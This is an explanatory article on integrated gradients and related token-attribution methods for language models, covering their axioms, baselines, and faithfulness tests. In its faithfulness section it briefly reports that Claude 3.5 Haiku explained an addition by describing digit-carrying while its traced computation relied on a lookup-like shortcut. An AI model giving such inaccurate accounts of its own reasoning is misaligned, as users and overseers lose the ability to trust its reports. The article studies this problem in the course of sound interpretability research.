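# Integrated gradients for token attribution in language models, and the difficulty of explaining negation, contrast, sarcasm and long-range dependencies

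## What token attribution tries to explain

Token attribution is a way of explaining a language model's output by giving each piece of the input text a score for its share in that output. The scores are usually shown as highlighted text, with one colour for words that raised the output and another for words that lowered it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced one of the most influential methods, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. They applied it to images, molecules and text. Text is the difficult case because a sentence often means something that no single word in it means. For example, "not bad" is praise although neither word is positive, and a sarcastic review can be negative even when all its words are praise.

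### What goes into a model and what comes out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can split into "sp" and "ending". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In DistilBERT, the small model in Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, an embedding has 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence enters the model as 7,680 numbers.

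A sentiment classifier takes a text such as a film review and returns one logit per class, say positive, neutral and negative. A logit is a raw score and can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which add up to 1.

A next-token predictor, the kind of model behind chatbots, does the same with far more classes. It gives every token in the vocabulary a logit for coming next. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write this as three steps. The network turns the embeddings $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ into a single vector $y$, a matrix $W$ turns $y$ into logits $z = Wy$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To write a reply, the system picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani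 and colleagues (2026) get the probability of a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is one reason many studies report log probabilities.

Classifiers often build on models such as BERT, which process each token using the text on both sides of it. Chatbot models process each token using only the text before it, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues explain in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025).

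An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target. For a classifier, the target is usually the logit or probability of one class. For a next-token predictor, it is the logit or log probability of one token, or the summed log probability of a whole reply.

### The question and the simplest answers

Token attribution tries to identify which input tokens produced an output, compared with some alternative input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without the cause. An attribution method therefore needs a baseline to represent the cause's absence. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros. Miglani and colleagues offer a more natural-sounding choice, which is to replace Palm Coast with Seattle in a prompt that begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL". The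 score then measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than Seattle, not the effect of naming a city at all.

In *ferret*, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran a sentiment classifier on a seven-token film review, "Great movie for a great nap!", and got probabilities of 0.92 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. With the positive class as the target, one attribution method gave 0.35 to each "great", 0.12 to "movie" and nothing to "nap". A heatmap of these scores would show both "greats" in dark red and leave "nap" white. Attanasio and colleagues take this to mean that "great" pushes the classifier towards positive regardless of the surrounding words, so it misclassifies the joke as positive.

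The sign of a score depends on the target. In Seldon's explanation of the negative class for a sentence containing both "love" and "dislike", "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one.

The simplest way to compute such scores uses only the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to each token's embedding $x_i$, written $\nabla_{x_i} f$. This gradient contains one slope for each number in the embedding, which measures how fast $f$ rises as that number rises and everything else stays fixed. Gradient methods start from the embeddings because slopes require quantities that can change by small amounts, and a token's place in the vocabulary list cannot. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens, and the length of each token's gradient vector is its score. Because a length is never negative, these scores cannot separate tokens that support the output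 from tokens that oppose it.

Gradient times input gives each token a signed score, the dot product $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the difference between the gradient and gradient times input as one between sensitivity and saliency. If a model outputs $5a + 2b$ and the input is $a = 0$, $b = 3$, the gradient is 5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the output is more sensitive to $a$. But $a$ contributed nothing to the output of 6, and gradient times input gives it a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 6.

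Occlusion removes or masks one token $i$, runs the model again and uses the drop in the output, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, as that token's score. It needs no gradients. Scoring every token in a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ runs.

A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a token's average effect over all orders of adding tokens. Start from the baseline, add the tokens one by one, and note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. Then average over every possible order:

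$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ is the set already present when token $i$ is added. Seven tokens can be added in 5,040 orders, so software samples some of these orders or uses another approximation.

These methods differ most clearly when the output depends on two inputs jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the question is how much of that increase to attribute to each input.

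- Occlusion gives 1 to each input, because setting either to zero sends the output to zero. The scores add up to 2, twice the change they should explain.
- Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output moves only when the later of the two arrives, and each is later in half of the orders.
- Gradient times input gives everything to $x_1$, because at $(1, 3)$ a small change in $x_2$ does nothing. Integrated gradients also gives everything to $x_1$.

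Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer the Shapley answer or their own. That is a fair verdict on a function this small, and it carries over to real models. These are scores for the film review, all from the same classifier and all with the positive class as target:

| Token | Shapley values (approximate) | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
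|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The plain gradient ranks "nap" first. Integrated gradients, in the version that multiplies by the input, gives every token a negative score for a class to which the model assigned a probability of 92%.

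### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. They warn against believing an explanation, such as the Shapley values here, because it makes sense. The explanation about "great" is plausible, but readers' agreement can't show whether it reflects what the classifier computed.

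Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust outputs with highlighted content words, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on sums such as 36 + 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school, and left out the lookup. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) illustrates the potential harm with a hypothetical physician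 who accepts a wrong diagnosis because the model's explanation cites sensible features such as the white blood cell count.

An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes sentiment data with two artificial tokens planted in the text, the first of which indicates the label. A classifier trained on data that included such texts scored 100% on a synthetic test set, while a similar classifier trained only on the original data scored no better than chance. The planted tokens determined the first classifier's output, so a faithful explanation has to highlight them. A person would then see meaningless strings highlighted, but not the words of praise or blame.

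Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone able to judge would already understand the model and need no explanation. They propose treating a highlighted text as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, and testing that claim on the model. They also describe, without endorsing it, an assumption behind such highlights that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This assumption fails even for the $\min$ function, where the effect of one input depends on the others.

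### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The most common tests delete tokens. (Doubts about them belong with the test results.) DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for a rationale $r$, meaning a set of highlighted tokens. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

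where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens and $f(r)$ is the output for those tokens alone. High comprehensiveness is good: the model needed what the explanation marked. Low sufficiency is good, which trips up many readers, because the formula measures what the model loses when it has only the highlighted tokens to go on. Either value can be negative, if the change makes the model more confident.

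*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a toy model with four features, which can stand for four tokens A, B, C and D. Its output, rescaled to probabilities, is 1.00 for the full text, 0.30 for C and D alone, 0.05 for A and B alone, and 0 for any single token. Suppose an explanation highlights A and B. Deleting them leaves C and D, so comprehensiveness is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, which shows that the model needed A and B. Keeping only A and B gives a sufficiency of 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95, which shows that they produce very little of the output by themselves.

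Attribution methods return scores and not sets, so someone has to decide how many top-scoring tokens count as highlighted. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids betting on one cut-off by averaging over several:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $r_k$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and $K$ is the list of cut-offs. The AOPC for sufficiency has $f(r_k)$ in place of $f(x \setminus r_k)$. In the toy model, deleting A alone costs 0.60 and deleting C alone costs 0.10, so with cut-offs of one and two tokens the results are:

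| Top two tokens, in order | Comprehensiveness at 1 and 2 tokens | AOPC | Sufficiency at 1 and 2 tokens | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00, 0.95 | 0.975 |
| C, D | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.525 | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.85 |

C and D have better comprehensiveness when two tokens are removed, but A and B score higher on the average, AOPC, because it is higher for rankings that put the most damaging token first.

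The idea comes from image classification, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) set out tests that destroy regions of a picture in order of their supposed relevance. DeYoung and colleagues applied it to text, with cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, ranking tokens by gradient gave an AOPC of 0.142 for comprehensiveness and 0.112 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking.

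For the review about the nap, Attanasio and colleagues report 0.41 and 0.09 for Shapley values, 0.34 and 0.21 for the plain gradient, and 0.00 and 1.00 for integrated gradients. The Shapley values, the most plausible scores for this review, also did best on these measures. The 1.00 for integrated gradients cannot be a measured fall, since the model's probability was only 0.92 to begin with. The likely reason is that *ferret* discards tokens with negative scores before it starts deleting, and integrated gradients gave every token in this review a negative score.

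Studies of next-token predictors apply the same idea in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks tokens and measures how far the log probability of an answer falls. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets embeddings to zero and tracks the probability of the correct next token. Liu and colleagues also set embeddings to zero, for the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens, but they report the change in log probability with its minus sign, so a more negative AOPC is better in their results. A change of −1.2 in log probability means the probability fell to about 30% of its original value.

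## How integrated gradients computes a score for each token

A function of one variable is enough to show why Sundararajan and colleagues wanted something better than the gradient. Their example is

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore rises with a slope of 1 until $x$ reaches 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises by 1. Only $x$ has changed, so it should get a score of 1. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0. A classifier's probability flattens in a similar way as it nears 1, so the words that made the probability high can have gradients close to zero.

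Integrated gradients averages the slope at many points between the baseline and the input. Here the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output. Potts (2022) ran both methods on this function in a notebook for a Stanford course and got 0 from gradient times input and 1 from integrated gradients.

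### The integral and the sum

Let $x_i$ be one of the numbers that enter the model and $x'_i$ its value at the baseline. Its score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ form a straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the real input, at $\alpha = 1$. All the coordinates of the input change together, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ each has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its real value.

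Computers approximate the integral by a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 10 steps, the points in the ReLU example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2. The slope is 1 at the first four points. The fifth is at the kink, $x = 1$, where software usually takes the slope of ReLU to be 0, and the other five are on the flat part, so the result is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With 100 steps, 49 points are below the kink and the result is 0.98. The result also depends on where the points are placed. Potts's short implementation uses 50 steps, starting at the baseline and stopping one step before the input, so half of its points have a slope of 1 and it returns exactly 1.

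With a single step, the only point in the sum is the real input. If the baseline is also zero, the formula becomes gradient times input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out. Gradient times input is therefore the crudest version of integrated gradients, and the ReLU example shows how wrong it can be.

### From embeddings to tokens

When the input is text, the numbers that enter the model are those in the token embeddings. For a text of $n$ tokens whose embeddings have $d$ numbers each, the procedure is:

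1. Look up the embedding of every token, and put a baseline embedding in each of the $n$ positions.
2. For each step $k$, move every embedding $k/m$ of the way from its baseline to its real value.
3. Run the model on each of these $m$ mixtures and compute the gradient of the target with respect to all $n \times d$ numbers.
4. Average the gradients over the steps, and multiply each average by the difference between the real number and the baseline number.
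5. Add up the $d$ products that belong to each token.

In symbols, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\,\bar{g}_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the token's embedding and $\bar{g}_{ij}$ is the average gradient for that number. For a ten-token sentence in DistilBERT, this turns 7,680 products into ten signed scores.

A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, applies this procedure to six short film reviews and a small sentiment classifier. It uses 500 steps and a baseline made entirely of padding tokens, the filler that makes short texts long enough for a model. The classifier gets at least seven tokens, so "Best film ever" is followed by four padding tokens. These four are the same in the review and the baseline, so their difference is zero and their scores are zero whatever the gradients are. Potts uses this property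 deliberately in his baseline for a larger sentiment model, RoBERTa. He replaces the words with padding but keeps the markers for the start and end of the text, so that the markers get no share of the output.

The last step, summing the products over the embedding, loses information. If one token has products of +3.0 and −2.9 and another has products of +0.1 and 0, both get a score of 0.1, although the first token had large, opposing effects on the output. A score near zero can therefore mean that a token had little effect or that its effects cancelled. Taking the length of the vector of products would distinguish these cases, but lengths are never negative and don't add up to the output. It's also unclear how a reader would use the separate products, since a single number in an embedding seldom means anything by itself. The products also depend on the choice of coordinates. If the embedding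 space is rotated and the model is adjusted to match, every product can change while the sum for each token stays the same.

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's score is the sum of the pieces' scores. If "spending" is split into "sp" and "ending", with scores of 0.3 and −0.1, the word gets 0.2. Unlike averaging the scores or taking the largest, summing them keeps the total over the text unchanged. Scores with opposite signs can again cancel.

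Software often rescales the scores before colouring the text, and some rescaling changes what the colours mean. The Captum tutorial divides all scores by the length of the vector they form, which preserves their signs and proportions. Potts first subtracts the text's average score from each token's score. A small positive score can then become negative, so the colours show whether a token scored above or below the average rather than whether it raised or lowered the output.

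### Completeness and how to check it

The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at point $\alpha$ on the line. When $\alpha$ grows by a tiny amount, each input moves by $(x_i - x'_i)$ times that amount, so by the chain rule the slope of $g$ is

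$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating this sum from 0 to 1, one term at a time, gives each input's score. The fundamental theorem says that integrating the slope of $g$ also gives the total change in $g$, from the output at the baseline to the output at the real input. The scores must therefore add up to that change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = f(x) - f(x')$$

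The sum over tokens has the same total, because it only groups the terms.

Networks with ReLU have kinks, where the slope doesn't exist, so in their original proof of completeness Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that $f$ is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this assumption is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 but is flat almost everywhere, so its slopes integrate to 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness under the stronger conditions that $f$ has a limit on its steepness and has a gradient at almost every point of the line from the baseline to the input. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail in special cases. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1),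 the whole line runs along the kink, where the gradient doesn't exist.

Because of completeness, the scores are in the same units as the model's output. Potts trained a small network on word counts from film reviews, and it wrongly classified a neutral sentence as positive: "No one goes unindicted here , which is probably for the best ." With an empty text as the baseline and the positive class as the target, "best" scored 0.43. The comma, the full stop, "probably" and "one" scored between 0.01 and 0.05, and "goes" scored −0.04. The scores add up to 0.52, which is how much higher the output for the positive class was than for an empty text, and "best" accounts for more than four fifths of it. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. This let them report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded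 atoms contributed 46% of a chemistry model's prediction and all other pairs −3%.

The same property is a check on the arithmetic. Run the model on the input and on the baseline, subtract, and compare the result with the sum of the scores. If the two differ by too much, use more steps. In the ReLU example, 10 steps leave a gap of 0.2 out of 1, which anyone would notice. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. In the Captum tutorial, with 500 steps, the gaps for the six reviews run from about 0.00005 to 0.0007. (The tutorial prints a probability next to each gap, but its scores explain the raw output before the conversion to a probability, so the gaps are in logits.)

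The check would also help with "Great movie for a great nap!", which the classifier rated strongly positive although all seven tokens had negative integrated-gradients scores for the positive class. If those scores cover the whole input, completeness implies that the output for the positive class was higher at the baseline than for the review. Either the baseline did produce a more positive output or something went wrong in the calculation, and comparing the two outputs would show which.

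Passing the check means the total is right, but the total may still be divided wrongly among the tokens, because errors in individual scores can cancel and many other divisions would give the same total.

### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They didn't rely on an empirical test because none they could think of could separate a bad method from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the input. If deleting the top-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the scores may be wrong, or the network may be responding abnormally to an image with missing pixels.

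Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient fails this requirement in the ReLU example. Integrated gradients meets it because features with the same value in the input and the baseline get a score of zero, so by completeness the feature that changed gets the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) add in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity, because a method could get the total right and give all of it to a feature that never changed.

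A companion axiom, which most later papers call dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature the output never depends on. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the slopes for such a feature are all zero.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, however different their internal workings. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

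$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks differ only in that $f$ subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and $g$ subtracts it before, and their outputs always agree. At the input (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, passes differences between input and baseline back through the network layer by layer. Its basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Each pair adds up to 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. The axiom matters in practice because training can end in different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights training produced. However, a method that satisfies the axiom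 can't distinguish models that compute the same outputs in different ways.

Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, justify it by calling attributions "a kind of forced linearization". Scores that add up represent any function as a sum, so they should at least preserve the sums it already contains. Linearity is useful for comparing classes, because subtracting the negative logit's scores from the positive logit's scores gives the scores for the difference between the two logits. It does not extend to a ratio of probabilities, because a ratio is not a weighted sum.

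The symmetry axiom applies when swapping two input variables never changes the output, as in a function of $x_1 + x_2$. If the two variables are also equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they must get equal scores. Language models seldom meet this condition because word order affects their output. The axiom is used mainly to argue for which path to take from the baseline to the input.

### Paths and cost sharing

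The proof of completeness works for any smooth path between the baseline and the input, not only a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues call the resulting attribution methods "path methods". Lerma and Lucas show how much the choice of path affects the scores, using the function $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If the path is drawn as a curve across the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so the scores always add up to 1. A straight line gives ½ to each, while a path along the bottom and then up the right-hand side gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

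*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves a related result, that a short list of axioms completely determines the scores for a given path, which leaves only the choice of path open to debate.

Economists had the straight-line version of integrated gradients decades earlier, as a way to divide shared costs. Suppose several customers share a telephone network and must split the bill. The cost depends on all their demands together, so there is no obvious price for each customer. One answer is to imagine all demands growing in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and to charge each customer for each extra unit the amount it adds to the total cost at that point. This is the integrated gradients formula, with demands as inputs, cost as output and zero demand as the baseline. The rule comes from the game theory of Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. According to *The Aumann-Shapley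 prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied it in 1978, to telephone rates, and two papers in 1982 justified it with axioms stated in economic terms.

The Shapley value, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Shapley-Shubik in this setting, adds customers one at a time, each with their full demand, and averages the results over all orders. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, whereas the straight line runs through its middle. The two rules therefore give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3). On the straight line, the inputs are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first is always smaller, so only its slope is nonzero and it gets the whole increase. Along the edges, the input that is added second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders splits the credit equally.

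Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours the straight line. The function is $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 2). The output is $2^{101}$, a product of a hundred 2s from $x_1$ and one from $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values split the output equally, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find naive. But setting either input to zero removes the entire output, so an equal split is the natural answer for someone who wants to know what happens when an input is missing. The choice depends on whether the question is about gradual change or about presence and absence. For words, the second question seems more natural.

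Sundararajan and colleagues had two practical objections to Shapley values. The first is the amount of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and evaluating even one order of adding them takes 10,000 runs of the network. This objection is weaker for short texts. A seven-token review has 128 subsets of tokens, so exact Shapley values take only 128 runs, about as many as integrated gradients may need. The second objection is that Shapley values use mixtures of input and baseline unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since the point halfway between a word's embedding and the baseline usually doesn't correspond to any word.

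### The dispute over uniqueness

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method using a single path that satisfies all their axioms. They used a theorem about cost sharing, published by Eric Friedman in 2004, to show that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy all the axioms.

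Both steps have gaps. Lerma and Lucas found one in the step about symmetry. The axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and still follow a curve in others. They constructed such a method but called it artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the more serious gap in the use of Friedman's theorem. The theorem relies on the facts that, in cost sharing, greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition holds for neural networks, where adding a word can lower an output. Without these restrictions, paths that double back satisfy the same four axioms, and they can give results that no average of one-way paths could. For example, for $x_1 x_2$, let the path go once anticlockwise around the unit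 square before it runs along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up correctly, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though the function never falls when $x_1$ rises.

They fix this by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their real values, no input may get a negative score. With this axiom added, they proved that for smooth functions, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over one-way paths. They extended the result to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. This class includes both integrated gradients and Shapley values, so the axioms still don't single out the straight line.

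Lundstrom and Razaviyayn did that in work they first posted in 2023. They proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies any one of these sets of conditions:

| Starting point | Conditions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single one-way path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
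| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, for smooth functions | Dividing products by their exponents, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. It rules out the curve of Lerma and Lucas because it forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs and baselines. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each score is proportional to its input. This makes sense for investors who share a return on pooled money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit it looks less natural for machine learning. Symmetric monotonicity says that if the output is never more sensitive to one input than to another, the first can't get a higher score per unit of change. The condition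 on products is the 100/101 rule from the example above. Continuity here means that if simpler functions approximate the model ever more closely, their scores approach the model's scores.

The mathematics is now sound, but it supports less than the 2017 claim suggested. Sarpong and Commey object that the theorems still depend on assumptions, because each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is too strong for the last three rows, which don't assume a path but do assume a baseline and at least one axiom that a user of Shapley values could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. None of the axioms is about language, and none requires a score to match what a reader would call a word's contribution.

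### The first results on text

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on two language tasks. For one, they trained a classifier on questions about tables to predict what type of answer each question calls for: a number, a date, a yes or no, or some other text. They used all-zero embeddings as the baseline and looked for trigger phrases that programmers could turn into rules. The high-scoring phrases were mostly ones already in common use as rules, such as "how many" for a number, but they also included "total number", which suggested a new rule. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the name "charles" got a high score for the yes/no class. The name has no bearing on whether a question is yes/no, so they treated this as an undesirable correlation that the classifier had learned. They could have tested this directly by replacing the name and running the classifier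 again.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also applied the method to English-to-German translation, using Google's neural translation system of the time. A translation has many output tokens, so the paper explained each one separately, with its probability as the target. The baseline set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", the German "und" got most of its score from "and", and "morgen" from "morning". The paper concluded that the results "make intuitive sense", which means only that they look plausible. Words that translate one for one are also the easiest case for a method that gives each word its own score.

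The researchers' best evidence that the scores can expose a real fault came from chemistry. In one network, several atoms of a molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it treated those atoms alike because it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. They could therefore confirm the fault suggested by the scores independently, which they had not done for the "charles" and translation results.

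Sundararajan and colleagues say at the end of their paper that they did not address interactions between input features or the logic the network uses. For example, in the question about Charles Oakley, a high score for "charles" does not show whether the name affected the prediction alone or only together with "did" at the start of the sentence.

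## The choice of baseline, path and target

Integrated gradients requires a choice of which input counts as empty, which path leads from it to the real text, and which output to explain. Each choice changes what the scores measure. Suppose a sentiment logit is a plain sum, with 2.0 from "good", 0.3 from "film" and 0 from "the". If the baseline token contributes nothing, these numbers are also the scores. If the baseline token contributes 0.5 in each position, the scores become 1.5, −0.2 and −0.5, and "film" appears to make the review less positive. Both sets of scores are correct, but the second measures how much more positive each word is than a mildly positive filler.

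### What counts as an empty text

The zero vector is a baseline borrowed from work on images, where a black picture is a natural blank. In language, a vector of zeros could lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning, as Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. The padding token is at least part of the vocabulary and is meant to fill space, but a model that has learned to handle padding has not necessarily learned to treat it as a missing word.

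The mask token is easier to justify as a baseline than the padding token. BERT and similar models are trained to fill in masked words, so the mask stands for "some word belongs here". Enguehard argues that its embedding should therefore be about equally close to every word, whereas an untrained padding embedding could be closer to some words than others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but for nearly the opposite reason. They suspect that training has changed the padding embedding, so it is no longer neutral.

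They also measured a model's output for texts made entirely of one filler. With 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for masks and between 0.69 and 1.12 for padding, so masks better fit the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero. With ten tokens, however, the output was 0.48 for masks and 0.97 for padding, so even masks are not close to neutral for a short review. An output near zero is also weak evidence that a text is empty, because a review with one strong word of praise and one of blame can produce it too.

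*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* provides a direct comparison, because its planted tokens are known to determine the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that integrated gradients ranked at the top for BERT, with a logit as the target. SST2 contains short film-review sentences, and IMDB contains long reviews. In the "ordered pair" rows, the label depends on which of two planted tokens comes first.

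| Planted evidence | Zero vector | Padding | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, one token | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| IMDB, one token | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Padding is the best choice in the first row and the worst in the other three, so results on one kind of evidence are a poor guide to results on another. The zero baseline gave exactly the same results as gradient times input, whether the sum had 100 steps or 1,000, and it is unclear why integration made no difference. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the baseline hardly mattered when the evidence was a single token. On both sets of film reviews, integrated gradients found at least 99% of the planted tokens with every baseline.

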